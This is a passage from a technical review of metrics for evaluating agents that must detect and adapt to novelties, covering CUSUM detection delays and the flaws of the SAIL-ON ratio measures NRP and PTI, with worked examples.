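2. After each observation $x$, add $\ln\left(P_1(x)/P_0(x)\right)$, which is positive if $x$ is more likely after the change than before it.
3. If the total is now negative, set it back to 0.
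4. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds a fixed threshold.

Take an agent that watches only whether it wins or loses, and suppose a novelty cuts its win rate from 80% to 40%. A loss adds $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ to the total, and a win adds $\ln(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$. With a threshold of 5, a run of ten games after the change might go like this:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
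| Result | loss | win | loss | loss | win | loss | loss | win | loss | loss |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 2.60 | 1.91 | 3.01 | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.51 | 5.61 |

The alarm comes at game 10. Before the change, the total falls by 0.33 per game on average, so the reset in step 3 keeps it near 0. This prevents a long run of good games from delaying detection of a bad one. Without the reset, 40 ordinary games would take the total to about −13, and the agent would need about 35 extra games after the change for the total to return to 0.

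A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Albert Shiryaev's formulation of this trade-off, one of several, dates from the early 1960s and treats the moment of change as random, with known probabilities. The observer can then weigh the probability of a false alarm against the expected delay. *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array* (2008) does this by setting a penalty $c$ for each unit of delay. With $c = 0.01$, 100 instances of delay count as much as one false alarm. If each miss again counts as 100 instances, the five-trial agent's penalty over the five trials is 0.2 for its false alarm plus 0.22 for its delays, or 0.42. The penalty for the agent that caught only the easy novelty is 0.80.

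In 1971, Gary Lorden dropped the assumption that the probability of a change at each moment is known. If the moment of change is unknown but not random, a false alarm has no well-defined probability, so he measured false alarms by the mean time between them when nothing changes. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains that he minimised the worst-case delay because no procedure has the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change. His worst case covers both the moment of change and the data seen before it. Moshe Pollak's later version takes the worst case over the moment alone and averages over the data, given that no false alarm has yet occurred.

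FN-CDT is closest to Pollak's version, because both average the delay over runs without an earlier false alarm. But evaluators average over switching points, while Pollak takes the worst one, and they stop each trial after a fixed number of instances. In the theory, the observer watches until the alarm comes, so no change is missed. The selection effect arises because a trial can end before the agent detects the change.

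### How fast could an agent be?

The amount of evidence that each observation carries limits the speed of detection. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures it:

$$D(P_1 \| P_0) = \sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

This is the average amount by which one observation after the change raises the CUSUM total, before any reset. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If $\gamma$ is the required mean time between false alarms, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

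$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(P_1 \| P_0)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that begin to make things up, explains the formula as the number of observations needed to gather enough evidence. To keep false alarms rare, the observer must gather $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence before acting, and each observation supplies $D$ units.

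If the agent that watches only wins and losses raises one false alarm per 1,000 games, $\ln\gamma$ is 6.91. A fall in win rate from 80% to 40% has a divergence of 0.382, so the formula gives a delay of 18 games. A fall to 70% has a divergence of 0.028 and a delay of 245 games, far more than the 100 novel levels in an Angry Birds trial.

The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, however, and one per 1,000 games is not rare enough. A simple counter shows the problem. It adds 1 for each loss, subtracts 1 for each win, never drops below 0 and raises the alarm at a set level. This is Page's procedure tuned for a fall to a 20% win rate. If $p$ is the chance of a loss and $q$ the chance of a win, the counter takes on average $e_0 = 1/p$ games to rise from 0 to 1, and $e_i = (1 + q\,e_{i-1})/p$ games to rise from $i$ to $i+1$. Adding these up gives exact averages, which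 include the game on which the alarm sounds:

| Alarm level | Games between false alarms | Games to detect a fall to 40% | Games to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 3 | 135 | 8.0 | 44 |
| 4 | 560 | 12.0 | 115 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 16.3 | 286 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 20.9 | 687 |

With the alarm set at 5, the counter gives false alarms less than half as often as the example allows, yet it detects the fall to 40% in 16 games, faster than the supposed minimum of 18. For the smaller fall, a counter that adds 3 for a loss, subtracts 1 for a win and raises the alarm at 24 is close to the CUSUM for that change. It goes about 1,060 games between false alarms and detects the fall to 70% in about 89 games. CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's criterion, a result that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) credits to George Moustakides,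 so 89 is a much better estimate of the real minimum than 245. A wait of 89 games is still most of a 100-game trial, and individual waits vary widely around the average, so many trials would end before the alarm.

Two things move a real agent's delay away from this minimum, in opposite directions. The first lengthens it: CUSUM needs to know $P_1$, which by definition an agent doesn't know in advance when the change is a novelty. In the table, with the alarm threshold at 5, the counter tuned for a drastic fall needs 286 games to notice a drop to 70%, about three times as many as the counter tuned for that drop. Part of the gap arises because the counter tuned for a drastic fall also raises fewer false alarms. Researchers have extended the theory to cases where less is known about the change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), for example, assumes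 only that the average of some quantity stays below a limit before the change and exceeds it afterwards.

Agents also see much more than wins and losses. In the hallucination work, a signal with 33 components carried an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of one), about nine times as much as a game result carries after the fall to 40%. An Angry Birds agent that tracks how blocks move may get strong evidence from one odd collision. If the agent's model treats a floating pig as impossible, seeing one is conclusive evidence of novelty. An agent that takes 50 levels to notice a floating pig has therefore failed in a way that an agent taking 50 games to notice a slightly stronger opponent has not, but FN-CDT is 50 for both.

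Gamage and colleagues found a related problem in their own design. They built NovPhy so that the old solution to a task stops working once the novelty arrives, which makes detection trivial because the agent only has to notice that its usual shot fails. They suggest separate detection trials in which the same solution works before and after the change, but they did not run any because they cared more about adaptation.

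*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) studies a setting closer to a trial of fixed length. It limits the probability of any false alarm within a stream of $T$ observations, which corresponds to the false-positive share. The lower bound on delay in this setting grows with $\ln T$, so an agent held to the same false-positive share has to be more cautious in a longer trial and will detect novelty more slowly.

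### Delay against false alarms

An agent's detection delay depends on its threshold. In the table of counters, the same rule takes 4 games to detect a novelty at one threshold and 21 games to detect the same novelty at another. Between levels 2 and 6, each step makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds about 4 games to the delay after a fall to 40%, as one would expect if delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

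An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve shows the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. The evaluator draws it by running the detector at many thresholds. Agent X is better than Agent Y without qualification only if its curve lies below Y's everywhere. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate. Fawcett and Provost introduced these curves in 1999 for monitoring tasks such as fraud detection.

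Pinto and colleagues call CUSUM charts and AMOC curves "preferable alternatives" to accuracy and recall, but adopt neither. They reject the CUSUM chart because it detects shifts in an average, while their protocol relies on a threshold that the agent reports. The objection is fair, since CUSUM is a detection method and cannot score an agent that detects changes by other means, but CUSUM can still show what delay was achievable.

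The objection that AMOC curves use an irrelevant false-alarm rate concerns only the horizontal axis, which evaluators could replace. Plotting the delay against the false-positive share, with misses counted in full, would keep the trial as the unit and still show the trade-off. The data exist wherever evaluators store the agent's estimates, and Sail-On Client already applies nine thresholds to them. A curve would also remove an incentive to game FN-CDT. An agent that reports novelty only when it is nearly certain will lose the hard trials from its average and keep the quick ones, which improves its score when evaluators publish only a single delay.

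### No measure does everything

Researchers in time-series anomaly detection, who look for temporary faults in data such as sensor readings, have the same difficulty combining correctness and speed. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) defined nine properties that a good measure should have and checked 37 existing measures against them. None had all nine. For example, a measure should improve when a method detects one more anomaly or raises an alarm earlier, and worsen with every added false alarm. It should not matter when in a normal stretch a false alarm occurs, as Pinto and colleagues also hold.

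One of them, Average Alert Delay, is FN-CDT in another setting, since it averages the delay over only the anomalies that a method detected. It has two of the nine properties: earlier alarms improve the score, and the timing of false alarms doesn't affect it. It lacks the most basic one. The proof compares a method that catches two anomalies immediately with a method that catches only the first, and both have an average delay of 0. The selection effect therefore follows from the formula, and no choice of test trials will remove it.

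Wagner and colleagues construct two measures that satisfy their requirements. The simpler one, LARM, shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. It awards at most 1 point in total for detections and deducts at least 2 for each false alarm, so a method that never raises an alarm scores 0 and ranks above one that detects every novelty but raises one false alarm. If we join the five trials into one series, the five-trial agent scores about −2.3 and the agent that caught only the easy novelty scores 0.2. This ranking is defensible for an operator who will switch off any system that raises false alarms, but strange for nearly everyone else. The second measure, ALARM, lets the user set how many false alarms one detection makes up for, with a default of two.

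Some of the nine properties don't carry over to SAIL-ON. An anomaly ends, and a second alarm during the same anomaly wastes an operator's time, so the properties penalise it. In SAIL-ON the novelty persists, so repeated reports of it are not a fault. In both settings, a measure that ranks agents by one number weights false alarms, misses and lateness against each other, and it is better to state those weights than to leave them implicit in a formula.

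### What one instance stands for

A delay of 4.3 means 4.3 levels in Angry Birds and 4.3 days in the smart home. An Angry Birds level may involve several shots, but the evaluators collect the agent's estimate only after the level, so an agent that notices the novelty on the first bird gets the same delay of 0 as one that notices on the last.

In image streams, the unit used to measure detection delay affects how algorithms rank, because familiar classes may continue to appear among the new ones after the switch. Suppose one image in ten shows the new class and the agent declares novelty on the third such image. The delay is then about 30 images. Gaudreault proposes a measure, Time To Detection, that counts only samples of the new class, up to and including the one on which the algorithm first recognises a novel pattern, and would give 3. This measures how many examples the algorithm needed,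 so it is suited to comparing algorithms across streams with different mixtures. The count of all images measures how long the algorithm ran before detecting the change, so it is suited to estimating exposure.

Detection delay can depend on the make-up of the stream even when it is counted in examples of the new class. Gaudreault points out that many stream algorithms hold unexplained samples in a buffer and discard those that stay too long. For these algorithms, a new class may be easier to find when three of its samples arrive in a row than when they are spread over a thousand images. Papers that report a delay should therefore also report the mixture and order of the stream.

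Outside the laboratory, the natural unit for detection delay is often time or money. A delay of 50 images is acceptable for a classifier that handles a thousand images a minute, because it lasts only three seconds, but 50 days of mislabelled activity in an elderly resident's home is much more serious.

### Harm before the alarm

Even in the right unit, a detection delay leaves out how much performance the agent loses before it detects the novelty. A simple estimate of that loss is the delay multiplied by the performance lost per instance. In the win-and-loss example, the fall to 40% reduces wins by 0.4 per game and takes about 16 games to detect, so the agent loses about 6.5 games that it would otherwise have won. The fall to 70% reduces wins by only 0.1 per game but takes about 89 games to detect, so the agent loses about 9. An agent that judges by results alone therefore loses more games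 to the mild novelty before detecting it than to the severe one, even though the counter for the severe one had rarer false alarms.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. For small changes, the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the drop in performance, so halving the drop makes detection take about four times as long and doubles the damage done in the meantime. The pattern breaks down when the agent detects the change by something other than the drop in performance, and the end of the trial limits both the delay and the damage. The pattern also doesn't apply to novelties that help or do no harm. For example, an agent that takes 60 levels to notice an extra sensor has at most missed a chance to use it.

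In some domains, a detection delay of even one instance is too long. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), on a scenario from SAIL-ON's military work, plans to use CDT and the average delay alongside the number of friendly casualties and whether the mission exceeded its time limit. Its agent score is 1 if the agent detects and characterises the novelty and completes the mission, 0.5 if it understands the change only well enough to justify aborting, and 0 if it suffers casualties without destroying the target or runs out of time. A jet that learns the missiles' true range by being hit has a short delay under any of the counting rules, but the loss appears in the casualty count. The 0.5 score rewards an agent that aborts on partial evidence, before it can say exactly what has changed.

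## Task performance after the novelty

A casualty count can score one military mission, but comparing agents across board games, video games and smart homes takes measures that work with any task score. SAIL-ON used two, novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI). In the organisers' retrospective, Holder and colleagues define them as

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}} \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

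Here α is the tested agent, β is the baseline agent, and $P$ is average task performance before or after the novelty, such as the share of games won. NRP compares the tested agent's performance after the novelty with the baseline's performance before it, so an NRP of 1 means the two are equal. PTI compares the two agents after the same novelty, and 0.5 means they did equally well.

The organisers describe PTI as the fraction of post-novelty performance attributed to the tested agent. This description is slightly odd because the agents play separately and have no joint total. Dividing PTI by 1 − PTI gives a number that is easier to interpret. For example, a PTI of 0.6 gives 1.5, which means that the agent scored 1.5 times as much as the baseline.

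Evaluators can calculate each measure over all novel instances (overall), the first 10% of them (initial) or the last 10% (asymptotic). SAIL-ON used all three forms of PTI (OPTI, IPTI and APTI) but only the overall and initial forms of NRP (ONRP and INRP). It left out asymptotic NRP, which would measure how close the agent's performance was to normal by the end.

### A worked example

The table gives invented win rates for three agents after a novelty. The baseline agent wins 80% of its games before the novelty. One of the other two agents adapts. The other is robust, meaning that it wins 72% of its games with or without the novelty, and it never reports a change.

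| Win rate after the novelty | First tenth | Overall | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Adapting agent | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Robust agent | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The adapting agent's overall NRP is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and its overall PTI is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.60. The same formulas give the other scores.

| Measure | Adapting agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
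| Overall NRP | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Initial NRP | 0.375 | 0.90 |
| Overall PTI | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Initial PTI | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Asymptotic PTI | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The adapting agent starts no better than the baseline and ends 1.8 times as good. The robust agent still does better overall because its performance never drops. Its CDT is zero, but neither NRP nor PTI depends on CDT.

Both formulas also leave out the tested agent's performance before the novelty. The robust agent won 72% of ordinary games, while the baseline won 80%. The organisers expect a tested agent to match the baseline before the novelty, but readers have to check this separately. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), on a Monopoly agent from the program, lists the agent's pre-novelty win percentage next to its NRP.

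### The same names for different quantities

The Monopoly study divides the agent's win ratio after the novelty by the baseline's before it, as the organisers did four years later, and credits the definition to the program's evaluators. Pinto and colleagues, however, define NRP as a share:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}} + P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}$$

On this version, the adapting agent scores 0.60/1.40 = 0.43, and the threshold to beat is 0.5 instead of 1. A ratio $r$ converts to a share $r/(1+r)$, so a ratio of 0.75 and a share of 0.43 describe the same performance.

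The conversion is exact only within a single trial. If an agent has ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 in two trials, its average ratio is 1. The corresponding shares are 0.33 and 0.60, and their average of 0.467 converts back to a ratio of 0.875. Pinto and colleagues average over trials after dividing, so their published shares can be converted only roughly to the organisers' NRP.

Sail-On Client has a third set of definitions. Its NRP is a plain ratio, but according to the documentation it uses the agent's performance on the last 100 samples of the test, so it is the asymptotic NRP missing from the organisers' list. Its overall PTI is a share, like the organisers' version, while its asymptotic PTI is a plain ratio of the agent's final performance to the baseline's. If the last tenth of the example is 100 images long, the three versions compare as follows.

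| Comparison | Organisers | Pinto and colleagues | Sail-On Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overall, against baseline before | NRP 0.75 | NRP 0.43 | none |
| Agent at the end, against baseline before | none | none | NRP 0.90 |
| Agent overall, against baseline overall | PTI 0.60 | none | PTI 0.60 |
| Agent at the end, against baseline at the end | PTI 0.64 | "asymptotic NRP" 0.64 | PTI 1.80 |

An "NRP" reported without a formula could therefore be 0.43, 0.75 or 0.90 for the same agent. An asymptotic PTI above 1 must be a plain ratio, since a share can't exceed 1 when scores are positive. In their smart-home study, Holder and colleagues cite an initial PTI above 1.0 as evidence that their agent exceeded its earlier performance on one novelty. Their results list an initial PTI of 0.511 and an initial NRP of 1.026, so they evidently meant NRP.

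Shares have an advantage over plain ratios when results are averaged across trials. Suppose two equally good agents have win rates of 0.2 and 0.4 in one trial, and 0.4 and 0.2 in the next. The ratios of the first agent's win rate to the second's are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 and make the first agent look 25% better. The first agent's shares of the combined win rate are 0.33 and 0.67, which average 0.5, the value for equal performance.

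The periods also vary in length. The smart-home researchers used 20 days, which is 10% of the whole 200-day trial, whereas 10% of the 150 to 170 novel days would be 15 to 17. The program's Sail-On Client code computes final accuracy over a series of increasingly long windows that all end at the last image. The longest can include images from before the switch. The code also puts the first novel image in the pre-novelty group, an off-by-one error that hardly matters in a test with hundreds of images.

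Printed formulas have similar faults. Gamage and colleagues' formula for final performance in NovPhy, the Angry Birds testbed, sums over $m+1$ tasks but divides by $m$. An agent that passed every task would score 1.1 when $m$ is 10, although they say the measure can't exceed 1. Pinto and colleagues' formulas have the same extra term, but its effect largely cancels when one average is divided by another.

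### Improvement within a trial

Pinto and colleagues regard NRP as the obvious first measure and propose two others to make up for its weaknesses. One is asymptotic novelty reaction performance (ANRP), which despite its name is the organisers' asymptotic PTI. The other, double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), compares the agent with itself:

$$\text{DNRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{last}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{first}} + P_{\alpha,\text{last}}}$$

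The adapting agent in the example has a DNRP of 0.72/(0.30 + 0.72) = 0.71, so it clearly improved. The robust agent has a DNRP of 0.5, as do an agent that collapses and never recovers and one that adapts on the first novel instance. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that a value near 0.5 can mean either no adjustment or an immediate one, so they recommend reading DNRP alongside ANRP.

Their published scores for two Angry Birds agents, A and B, are enough to estimate how the agents and the baseline performed under the novelty, relative to the baseline's normal level. An NRP of 0.48 means that the agent scored 0.48/0.52, or 92%, of the baseline's normal level. An ANRP of 0.65 means that it scored 1.86 times as much as the baseline did under the novelty, so the baseline must have fallen to about half its normal level. The last two columns of the table give these estimates, which are approximate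 because they treat averages over trials as if they came from one trial, and because NRP covers all the novel levels while ANRP covers only the last ten.

| Agent | Novelty | Published category | NRP | ANRP | DNRP | Agent's score, % of normal | Baseline's score, % of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 108 | 113 |
| B | 2 | bonus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 117 | 113 |
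| A | 4 | bonus | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 96 | 96 |
| B | 14 | bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 92 | 50 |
| B | 1 | neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 18 | neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 69 | 52 |
| B | 15 | hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 14 | 5 |
| A | 15 | hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents' results on novelty 2 give a baseline estimate of 113%, which suggests that the approximation is good. On novelty 15, Agent B scored only 14% of the normal level, but it has the highest ANRP of all because the baseline did even worse. An agent that performs too poorly to be useful after the change can therefore rank first by ANRP or PTI, and the problem shows up only in NRP.

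Agent B's DNRP casts doubt on Pinto and colleagues' conclusion, based on its ANRP of 0.74, that it adapted to novelty 15. Agent B took about eight novel levels on average to declare this novelty. If it had played those levels only as well as the baseline and then jumped to its final performance, its average over the first ten levels would have been about 6.6% of normal and its DNRP about 0.67. The published DNRP is 0.50, so Agent B was probably ahead of the baseline from the first novel level. It either coped with the change without adapting or adjusted before its estimate crossed the detection threshold.

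Small differences in these scores mean little. If each level were pass-or-fail and both agents had even odds of passing, an ANRP averaged over 50 trials would have a standard error of about 0.016. Angry Birds scores are not pass-or-fail, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the gap between Agent A's ANRP of 0.49 and Agent B's 0.51 on novelty 2 could be due to chance. The only difference reported as tested, Agent A's DNRP of 0.53 on novelty 4, was significant at the 5% level.

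### Helpful, harmful and neutral novelties

The table's categories come from Pinto and colleagues. A bonus novelty raises the best achievable score above the baseline's normal level, a hazard lowers it below that level, and a neutral novelty leaves it about the same.

Other researchers classify novelties differently. In *NovGrid*, a set of small grid worlds where an agent fetches keys and opens doors, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) classify them by how they change the length of the best solution. A barrier novelty makes the best solution longer, a shortcut novelty makes it shorter, and a delta novelty leaves its length unchanged. In *NovelGym*, a Minecraft-like grid world, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) classify them by their effect on the agent. A detrimental novelty hinders the agent's task, a beneficial one lets the agent work more efficiently, and a nuisance affects neither the task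 nor the agent's picture of the world.

The three schemes give different results even when the only novelty is a locked door. The table assumes that the agent always opened the door before it was locked and that its score depends only on whether it gets through.

| Change to the door | Pinto and colleagues | Balloch and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a different key | neutral | delta | detrimental |
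| Needs two keys | neutral | barrier | detrimental |
| Needs no key | neutral | shortcut | beneficial |

Pinto and colleagues' scheme can't separate the three changes, because an agent that has adapted gets through the door in every case. If the score also penalised extra steps, the two-key door would count as a hazard and the keyless door as a bonus. Each change's category therefore depends on how evaluators score the task.

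A novelty is defined as a bonus if the best agents can beat the baseline's ordinary performance, so the label also depends on how good the baseline is. If the baseline is mediocre, the best agents could beat it with no novelty at all. This may be why novelty 14 is labeled a bonus even though it seems to have halved the baseline's score. The label describes what an ideal agent could gain and doesn't measure how much an unadapted agent will lose.

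NRP is most likely to mislead when a novelty makes the task easier. Suppose that a novelty raises the baseline's score from 0.80 to 0.95 while the tested agent scores 0.90. Its NRP is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, which looks like successful adaptation. But its PTI is 0.90/1.85 = 0.49, so it did slightly worse than an agent that ignored the change would have done.

Some agents, by design, can't take advantage of a helpful novelty. OTACON, the smart-home agent, starts adapting only if the change has hurt its performance, because its developers wanted to avoid pointless retraining. That is a sensible precaution against nuisances, but OTACON also won't retrain to use new sensors if its old model still works.

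### Where the formulas break down

When the baseline falls to zero, every agent with any success gets a PTI of 1, so an agent that wins 1% of its games gets the same score as one that wins 70%. If both the agent and the baseline score zero, PTI is zero divided by zero, and Pinto and colleagues set ANRP to 0 in that case. Sail-On Client's plain ratio is undefined whenever the baseline scores zero.

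A baseline can easily lose every game in a single trial's asymptotic period, because the period is short. For example, a baseline that wins 20% of its games has an 11% chance of losing ten in a row. Adding up results over all trials before dividing would mostly avoid the problem, but trials with high scores would then have more influence on the result.

A military test could have the same problem. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* describes a plan to use Pinto and colleagues' three reaction measures alongside a mission score of 1 for success, 0.5 for a justified abort and 0 for failure. If the baseline fails every mission after the novelty, an agent that justifiably aborts every mission gets an ANRP of 0.5/(0 + 0.5) = 1 on that score, the same as an agent that destroys the target every time. NRP does distinguish the two agents. If the baseline succeeded every time before the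 novelty, the aborting agent's NRP is 0.33 as a share and the successful agent's is 0.5.

Negative scores are a more serious problem because they can make better performance look worse. In a task that charges penalties, an agent that averages −10 is better than a baseline that averages −30, yet its PTI is −10/−40 = 0.25, which would normally mean it is worse. If the agent averages 10 and the baseline −8, PTI is 10/2 = 5. NRP can also rank agents in the wrong order. With a normal level of −20, an agent that scores −40 has an NRP of 2, while one that scores −10 has an NRP of 0.5.

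Unbounded scores, such as points in Angry Birds, work in the PTI only if zero means no achievement. An agent with 60 points against a baseline's 40 has a PTI of 60/100 = 0.60. If the game's designers gave everyone 100 points for taking part, the PTI would be 160/300 = 0.53 for the same play.

Even when scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible PTI depends on how much the novelty lowers the baseline's score. If the baseline still scores 0.80 after the change, a perfect agent gets only 1/1.80 = 0.56. If the baseline scores 0.40, a perfect agent gets 1/1.40 = 0.71. A PTI of 0.55 is therefore close to the maximum on a mild novelty but well below it on a severe one, and averaging PTI over novelties gives most weight to those that hurt the baseline most.

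A weak baseline inflates both measures. If the baseline in the worked example scored 0.50 before the novelty and 0.25 after it, the adapting agent's overall NRP would rise from 0.75 to 1.20 and its PTI from 0.60 to 0.71, although its play hadn't changed. A paper could then report the NRP of 1.20 as evidence that the agent "exceeded pre-novelty performance", when it had only exceeded the pre-novelty performance of a weak baseline. Pinto and colleagues averaged three competition entrants for their Angry Birds baseline, which also makes it weaker than the best of the three would be.

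A measure based on differences avoids some of these faults:

$$\text{share of loss regained} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} - P_{\beta,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}} - P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

The adapting agent regains (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 50% of what the baseline lost, and 80% by the last tenth. Adding 100 points to every score doesn't change the result, and the measure also handles negative scores. It works only for novelties that hurt the baseline substantially. If the baseline loses little, the small denominator magnifies noise. If the novelty helps the baseline, the denominator becomes negative, so the agent with 0.90 against a baseline of 0.95 would appear to have regained 33%.

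No single ratio works in every case, but the underlying averages take little space to print. The smart-home software already computes performance before and after the novelty and tests whether the drop is significant. Readers who have these figures for both agents can calculate whichever ratio suits the novelty.

### Measures from transfer learning

Researchers in transfer learning, who study how training on one task helps with another, had met much the same problem before SAIL-ON. They usually compare a learner that has practised an earlier task with one that starts the new task from scratch. Three of their measures are common:

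- Jumpstart is the gap between the two learners at the very start of the new task.
- Time to threshold is the amount of practice a learner needs to reach a set level of performance.
- Area under the curve is the total performance a learner accumulates over the whole period.

Initial PTI and NRP serve the same purpose as jumpstart, and overall NRP is closely related to area under the curve. In NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues compute the area under the success curve by averaging the pass rate over all the novel tasks. For the adapting agent this would be 0.60, the numerator of its overall NRP. Gamage and colleagues report the area and the final pass rate without dividing by a baseline. This avoids the problems of ratios, but a reader can't tell from a low score alone whether the agent was poor or the novelty severe.

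SAIL-ON's baseline never learns, so NRP and PTI can measure whether an agent did better than one that didn't adapt, but not whether it did better than one that learned from scratch. If a fresh learner began at 0.10, the adapting agent's jumpstart would be 0.20, which would measure how much its old knowledge still helped. A negative jumpstart would mean that its old knowledge was hurting its performance.

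Balloch and colleagues argue that transfer learning is the field closest to novelty adaptation. They note that transfer learning may pair any two tasks, while a novelty always turns the old task into a related one, and the agent must adapt as it goes. Since most of the old task survives, an agent that discards everything it knows should be at a disadvantage. This happened with OTACON, where complete retraining on novel data alone gave poor performance and slower adaptation. Evaluators could check for the same effect in other domains by adding an agent that learns from scratch as a second baseline, without changing any of the SAIL-ON formulas.

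*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the measures built into NovGrid, which are close to those of transfer learning. Adaptive efficiency is the number of interactions the agent needs after the novelty before its performance settles. One-shot adaptive performance is its performance after a single attempt in the changed world, and asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which it settles. Resilience is the agent's best performance before the novelty minus its unadapted performance afterwards, so, confusingly, it is higher for agents whose performance drops more.

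### NovelGym's five measures

NovelGym's designers drop the baseline altogether and describe each agent's whole curve. The agent has to craft a pogo stick in 13 steps, such as breaking a block of platinum, trading it for titanium and collecting rubber. It trains until it can do this reliably. The evaluators then introduce a novelty, measure the immediate damage, let the agent practise until its performance meets a convergence criterion, and test it again. Goel and colleagues report five numbers:

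1. The success rate before the novelty.
2. Novelty impact, which is that rate minus the success rate immediately after the change.
3. Time to adapt, which is how long the agent takes to meet the convergence criterion.
4. The success rate after adaptation.
5. Post-adaptation efficiency, which compares the time the agent takes to complete the task before the novelty and after adapting to it.

The adapting agent's novelty impact would be its win rate before the switch minus its win rate just after. If it had won 80% of its games before the switch, the impact would be 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Its success rate after adaptation would be 0.72. Neither measure risks division by zero, and both keep the units of the task.

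The experiments compared two kinds of agents on five novelties, with ten runs each. The hybrid agents follow a plan and use reinforcement learning only when a step fails. The transfer agents carry over a network trained for 4 million steps and continue training it. The table shows results for the plain version of each, without the curiosity mechanism that the researchers also tried. All of them succeeded every time before the novelty.

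| Novelty | Agent | Novelty impact | Steps to adapt | Success afterwards | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | hybrid | 0.69 | 68,160 | 1.00 | +116.9 |
| | transfer | 1.00 | 114,240 | 0.97 | +63.1 |
| Trader needs distance | hybrid | 0.50 | 96,480 | 0.96 | +122.8 |
| | transfer | 0.94 | 350,880 | 0.96 | +89.3 |
| Fenced trees | hybrid | 0.41 | 66,400 | 0.95 | +168.7 |
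| | transfer | 1.00 | 701,760 | 0.92 | +90.9 |
| Crafting table on fire | hybrid | 1.00 | 252,000 | 0.95 | +142.5 |
| | transfer | 1.00 | 127,200 | 0.96 | +103.3 |
| Chest of ingredients | transfer | 0.01 | 24,000 | 0.98 | −3.5 |

The efficiency measure shows differences that a success rate misses. On the axe novelty, the hybrid agent adapted in fewer steps than the transfer agent and then succeeded every time, but its new way of doing the task was longer. Its solutions were longer on all four harmful novelties. If NRP used win rate, the two agents would score almost the same after adaptation.

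Two of the paper's statements don't fit its results. The printed formula for post-adaptation efficiency subtracts the time after the novelty from the time before it, so an agent that slowed down would get a negative score. But the reported scores are marked "lower is better" and are positive for the novelties that add work, so the researchers must have subtracted the other way round. They also state that the hybrid agents adapted faster on every novelty, but on the fire novelty the plain transfer agent needed about half as many steps as the hybrid.

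Goel and colleagues' handling of the chest shows how an evaluation can miss a helpful novelty. The chest contains everything needed for the pogo stick, but the hybrid agents never looked inside because no step of their plan failed. Goel and colleagues conclude that the chest was not a novelty for those agents and leave their cells empty. This is consistent with their definition of novelty as relative to the agent, but it leaves the missed opportunity out of the results. The transfer agents' 24,000 steps don't measure adaptation time either, because those agents' performance never dropped and they trained for a fixed period.

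Adaptation times in NovelGym are much longer than in SAIL-ON. If one attempt at the pogo stick lasts 300 steps, 68,160 steps are more than 200 attempts, twice the number of novel levels in an Angry Birds trial. Goel and colleagues note that robots in the real world will rarely have the chance to practise this much. NovelGym has no hidden switch to novelty and no detection score, so it measures only adaptation.

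### Time to recovery

NovelGym measures time to adapt, but none of the SAIL-ON scores does, so agents that recover at different speeds can score the same. For example, two agents might face 100 novel instances with the baseline from the worked example. The sudden agent plays at 0.30 for 29 instances, then works out the change and plays at 0.72 for the rest. The gradual agent plays at 0.30 for ten instances, at 0.62 for the next 80, and at 0.72 for the last ten. Both average 0.598 overall, 0.30 in the first tenth and 0.72 in the last, so all five SAIL-ON scores are identical.

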